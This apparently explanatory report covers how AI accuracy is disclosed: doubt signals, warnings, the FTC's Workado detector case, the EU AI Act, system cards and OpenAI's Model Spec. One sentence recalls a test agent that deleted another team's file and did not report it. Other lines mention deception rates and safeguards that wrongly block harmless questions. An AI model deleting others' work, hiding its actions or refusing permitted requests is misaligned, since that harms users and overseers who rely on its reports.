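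The method also depends on the model's confidence being higher when its answer is more likely to be right. If the model has high confidence in a wrong answer, matching the wording to that confidence would make the error more convincing.

An imperfect signal can still be useful. Suppose the 90% system expresses doubt in 80% of rare cases and 10% of common ones. In a hundred answers, it will express doubt 24 times, on 16 rare cases and 8 common ones. The doubtful answers will be right about 71% of the time and the others about 96%. A user who could get 75% right on her own would do slightly better by answering the doubtful cases herself. If the system hedged every answer, she couldn't use its doubts to decide which ones to check.

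### General warnings

A permanent notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" has the same weakness, because it appears beside both right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on whether people notice false information from AI. General warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects of those reviewed.

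The most direct test in the review is a 2026 randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu. Medical students used ChatGPT to help them reach a diagnosis, and only some saw the standard warning that it can make mistakes. The warning did not significantly change how they used its advice, perhaps because they already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

Warnings can also reduce people's reliance on AI without helping them judge when to rely on it. In 2025, Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic questions and numerical estimates. They tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was least sure of, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but none generally made people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Some participants became more confident after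 making bad decisions. Spearing and colleagues similarly found that year that a warning about AI as a source made people trust it less in general, but specific false claims from AI influenced them as much as before.

Blanchard and colleagues separate a warning's possible effects on whether a user suspects an answer, whether she checks it, and whether she still relies on it. Suppose a warning raises the share of wrong answers a user suspects from 40% to 60%. If she checks half of those answers and finds the error in half of the ones she checks, the share of errors she catches rises only from 10% to 15%. An experiment measuring suspicion would show a large effect, while one measuring final decisions might show none.

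This may explain why making answers easier to check seems to work better than reminding users to be careful. According to the review, links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Few of the studies directly measured whether users became suspicious or checked answers, so how warnings affect their decisions remains partly guesswork.

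Most of these experiments also tested a warning on its own. In practice, the organisation that posts the warning usually advertises the system too, and Blanchard and colleagues point out that promoting a tool as reliable can suppress the doubt the warning is meant to raise.

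## Rules and documents that disclose what a system can do

The researchers in those experiments chose the accuracy figures and knew which were true, but most buyers cannot check the figures that sellers choose. Regulators have begun to demand evidence for these figures, and some developers publish long documents about their models' test results and limits.

### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that highlights sentences likely to come from an AI. Until June 2024, it advertised that the tool could tell human writing from AI writing, including text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, with 98% accuracy, or in some places 98.3%. It also claimed that the tool was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. For about a year, it charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

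The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law on deceptive advertising, says in its *Complaint* against Workado that students in Norway built the model behind the company's tool. They made it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, then tested it on academic text, other text and a mixture of the two, and published the results. Workado advertised the students' result for academic text and ran no tests on the kinds of text its customers submitted.

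| What the students measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on a mix of human and AI text that was not academic | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written, non-academic text that the model detected | 53.2% |

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, and one of its directors commented that the product "did no better than a coin toss". The complaint supports a narrower claim, because the 53.2% covers only texts that an AI had written. A coin would also catch about half of those, but it would wrongly flag about half of the human texts too. The detector seems to have made that second mistake much less often. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from the same test, and people had written half of the texts in it, the share of human texts that the model judged correctly, h, follows from

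(53.2 + h) / 2 = 74.5, so h = 95.8%.

With these two rates, the tool's accuracy depends on how many of the texts come from an AI.

| Share of texts that an AI wrote | Accuracy | Share of flagged texts that an AI really wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5% | 58% |
| 50% | 74.5% | 93% |
| 90% | 57.5% | 99% |

For a teacher whose students rarely use AI, the detector would be right about 91.5% of essays, but roughly four in ten of the essays it flagged would be a student's own work. For a marketing agency that checks mostly AI drafts, it would be right less than 60% of the time, but nearly every draft it flagged would be AI-written. No mix of these texts would raise the accuracy to 98%, so Workado's claim was wrong for its customers however it is interpreted. The FTC's 53% also describes the tool poorly for anyone who doesn't know which texts it covers.

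### What the FTC ordered

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 imposes three main duties on it.

The first allows Workado to make claims about how well its products detect AI content only if the claims are not misleading and the company already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Such evidence must be tests or other expert evidence that qualified people have produced objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate.

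Workado must also keep the records behind that evidence, including the test data, the proportion of each kind of text, and the steps it took to keep training texts out of the test. It must record why it thinks the test data suit the product's expected uses. This requirement addresses the original problem, since Workado could hardly have justified using research abstracts to test how well the product handles marketing copy. The company must also keep evidence that contradicts its claims, such as customer complaints.

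Finally, Workado had 180 days to email its subscribers. The prescribed message states that the company claimed 98% accuracy, that the FTC considers the claim unproven and that the company has stopped making it. It omits the 74.5%, the 53.2% and the fact that the original figure came from academic text. A customer who had believed the 98% claim would know to expect lower accuracy but not how much lower, and might conclude that the tool was useless.

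The FTC's order does not fine Workado for its past claims, but each future violation could cost the company up to $53,088. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, a client alert by the law firm Crowell (2025), cautions that the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing.

In its earlier *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the FTC wrote that Workado would also have to describe its supporting evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim, which would have let people see it before they bought. The final order has no such provision, although its definitions still refer to one by title. The FTC probably removed the requirement before the public could comment, because the April announcement did not list it and the FTC later described the final order as unmodified.

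Two campaign groups asked the FTC to strengthen its order on Workado. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted the company to submit its algorithms to independent testing (EPIC, 2025). The Center for AI and Digital Policy also wanted it to publish on its website how effective its tools are. The FTC declined both requests, saying that the existing provisions were adequate and that a company's evidence could include independent tests. Workado can therefore comply without publishing an accuracy figure.

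### The EU AI Act's duties on accuracy

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to state an accuracy figure (Articles 13 and 15). Providers are the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own names. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

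Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have a level of accuracy appropriate to their purpose. The provider must state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also include, among other things, the system's intended purpose, the accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

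A provider that followed both articles could not have used Workado's 98.3% figure, because that accuracy was measured on research abstracts and a marketer can't expect it. However, the instructions go to "deployers", the organisations that use a system in their work. The two articles give a job applicant whom the system rejects no right to see those instructions. The high-risk category would probably exclude a detector sold to marketers and a chatbot used for everyday questions, but it might include a detector that a school used to police exams.

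Neither article applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley), six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have taken effect. Its new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. They were delayed because the EU's standards committee needs time to publish technical standards, and providers who follow those standards will be presumed to comply with the law (Data Protection Report, 2026). Until the standards are published, providers have little guidance on what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is.

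| | FTC order | Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Workado | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Must they state an accuracy figure? | No, but they need evidence for any claim they make | Yes, in the instructions for use |
| Who receives the information? | Subscribers, in one email, and the FTC on request | Organisations that use the system |
| When does it apply? | Since August 2025 | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

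### From model cards to system cards

Developers were publishing information about their models' limits before any of these rules existed. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every trained model come with a "model card", a one- or two-page document describing its intended uses, its training and test data, and its known weaknesses. The card would also break down test results by conditions that might affect them, such as the age or skin type of people in photographs, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for one group.

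The Norwegian students did something similar when they published separate results for academic and other text. Anyone who found their page could see that the model was much weaker outside academic writing. Workado used one of the results in an advertisement and left that information out.

Leading laboratories now publish much longer system cards, which cover the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, is 319 pages long, but it still omits some information that Mitchell and colleagues wanted included in a document of a page or two. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not disclose the models' training data, size, architecture or training methods.

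How much this omission matters to a user depends on the product. For Workado's customers, a description of the training data would have been the clearest warning, because few people would expect a model trained on research abstracts to be an expert on advertising copy. A general-purpose model learns from such varied material that a description of it would help a user less than test results on tasks like her own.

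### The Fable 5 card and its launch page

The Fable 5 card covers two products built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went first to selected partners, and Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards. The card explains this difference, but it can still be hard to tell which results apply to the product a customer gets. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

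The safeguards can also change which model answers a request. Among the same corrections, Anthropic updated the card to describe a safeguard on the development of advanced language models, which makes the system fall back to an Opus model, from another Claude line. Scores for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 do not indicate the quality of those answers. Anthropic also warned, according to *Behold Mythos!*, that the precautions were imperfect and could hinder performance inappropriately. If the system wrongly blocks a biologist's harmless question, the biologist sees a failure that a test of the unprotected model would not detect.

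On the launch page, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. It expected Fable 5 to behave similarly because the underlying model is the same. This is a reasonable inference about the model's tendencies, and Anthropic presented it as one, but a direct test of the released version would be better evidence.

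The card includes some details of test conditions that a buyer could use. For example, the original card reported that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, the simulated vending machine business, at "max effort", the setting at which the model does the most work on a task. Anthropic corrected this to "high effort". Someone who assumes that the most expensive setting always gives the best results could save money by reading the corrected line. But Vending-Bench covers a narrow set of tasks, and a company that wants help with contracts would need to find a test closer to that work or run its own trial.

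A buyer also needs to know how results vary between runs. An average score can't show this, so a useful card would include the share of tasks the model solved on every run.

Anthropic's launch page describes a scientific model that Mythos 5 trained "with only high-level human input". Anthropic says this model outperformed a recent one from the journal *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. It planned to publish the results in the following months, so readers could not examine them at launch. The page also includes feedback from early-access customers who ran their own tests, and it refers readers to the system card for the full safety and capability tests.

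Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch page for the November upgrade, opens with a similar list. In pre-release testing, the models designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These are extraordinary results and belong on a launch page, but the opening doesn't state how many other problems the models attempted. People also tend to raise their expectations most after seeing an AI succeed at something people find hard, so readers may infer more about how the models handle routine office work than a result in black-hole physics can support.

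A system card is less promotional than a launch page, but it is still a company's account of its own product. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, begins by calling the model the company's most capable and listing the fields in which it advances the state of the art.

### What a model tells users about its limits

A model can also disclose its limits in conversation, where users will see them without opening another document. OpenAI describes how it wants its models to do this in its Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised the spec around five values, including honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as meaning that a model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and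 what it is uncertain about.

For the ticket-booking assistant, the first part might mean admitting that its timetable is a month old. The second would mean reporting that it had paid for a ticket without checking the platform change, and the third would mean asking which of two Fridays the traveller meant. Truthfulness about actions is especially important for agents, because a user may have no other way to find a mistake. The agent in Gray Swan's test that deleted another team's file and didn't mention it would have failed this standard.

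The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so it is not evidence of how often they do. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers, and so do not teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases.

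Honesty about uncertainty is often difficult. A model that is 70% sure of its answers could add a caveat to every one and overwhelm the user, or leave the caveats out and be wrong three times in ten without warning. A truthful model can also be confident and wrong, so measurements, such as how often its answers without caveats are right, are needed to show whether users can rely on its statements about itself.

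### Should disclosure be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory disclosure is that users can't test a company's claims themselves. The average consumer, EPIC points out, has to rely on the company's promises. It cites an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose maker advertised an accuracy of 76% to 83%. Some hospitals bought it, even though they have far more expertise than the average consumer. A later study of 27,000 patients found that the accuracy was closer to 63% and that the algorithm had missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.

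Voluntary disclosure also puts honest companies at a disadvantage. A seller who publishes 74.5% will lose customers to a rival who advertises 98%, unless someone makes the rival prove it. The FTC argued when it announced the Workado case that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate providers to reach consumers.

Cost is a weak objection to requiring accuracy figures for a narrow product. Workado could have run its detector on 100 marketing texts whose authors it knew. If the true accuracy on those texts was 74.5%, the margin of error would have been about 8.5 percentage points, easily small enough to rule out the advertised 98%. The objection is much stronger for a general-purpose model. A developer that wanted separate figures for 50 kinds of task, with 200 test cases for each, would need 10,000 cases and someone to check the answers. A rule could limit the burden by requiring figures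 only for the uses a company advertises.

Published figures also go out of date. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the first card described the newest Fable model for only 12 weeks and the second for only 10. The first card's description of one safeguard was obsolete within two days. Putting a date and version number on every figure would at least warn readers. Requiring companies to update the figures when the product changes would help more, though it would add to the cost.

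The most serious objection is that nobody may read the documents. There seems to be no published study of how many users open a system card or instructions for use, or of whether doing so changes what they expect from the system or how they use it. The nearest evidence comes from the experiments on accuracy labels. In the simulated market, the labels helped people choose better systems but did not change how much they delegated. Those labels were a few words long and appeared when people were choosing, so a 319-page card that customers have to look for is likely to have less effect.

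A document can protect people who never read it. The FTC took its 74.5% and 53.2% figures from results the Norwegian students had published, so their disclosure helped end Workado's 98% claim even if none of its customers had read it. Journalists and corporate buyers can similarly pass on what they find in a system card. This works slowly, though. Workado made accuracy claims on its website from at least November 2022, and the FTC did not announce its case until April 2025.

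A short disclosure beside the claim could reach buyers sooner. The advertising inquiry into Google's Gemini video ended with a similar remedy, with Google keeping the video viewable next to an explanation of how it was made. For Workado, one sentence on the product page would have been enough: "Our detector is 98.3% accurate on research abstracts but at most 74.5% accurate on other writing, where it misses almost half of AI text."
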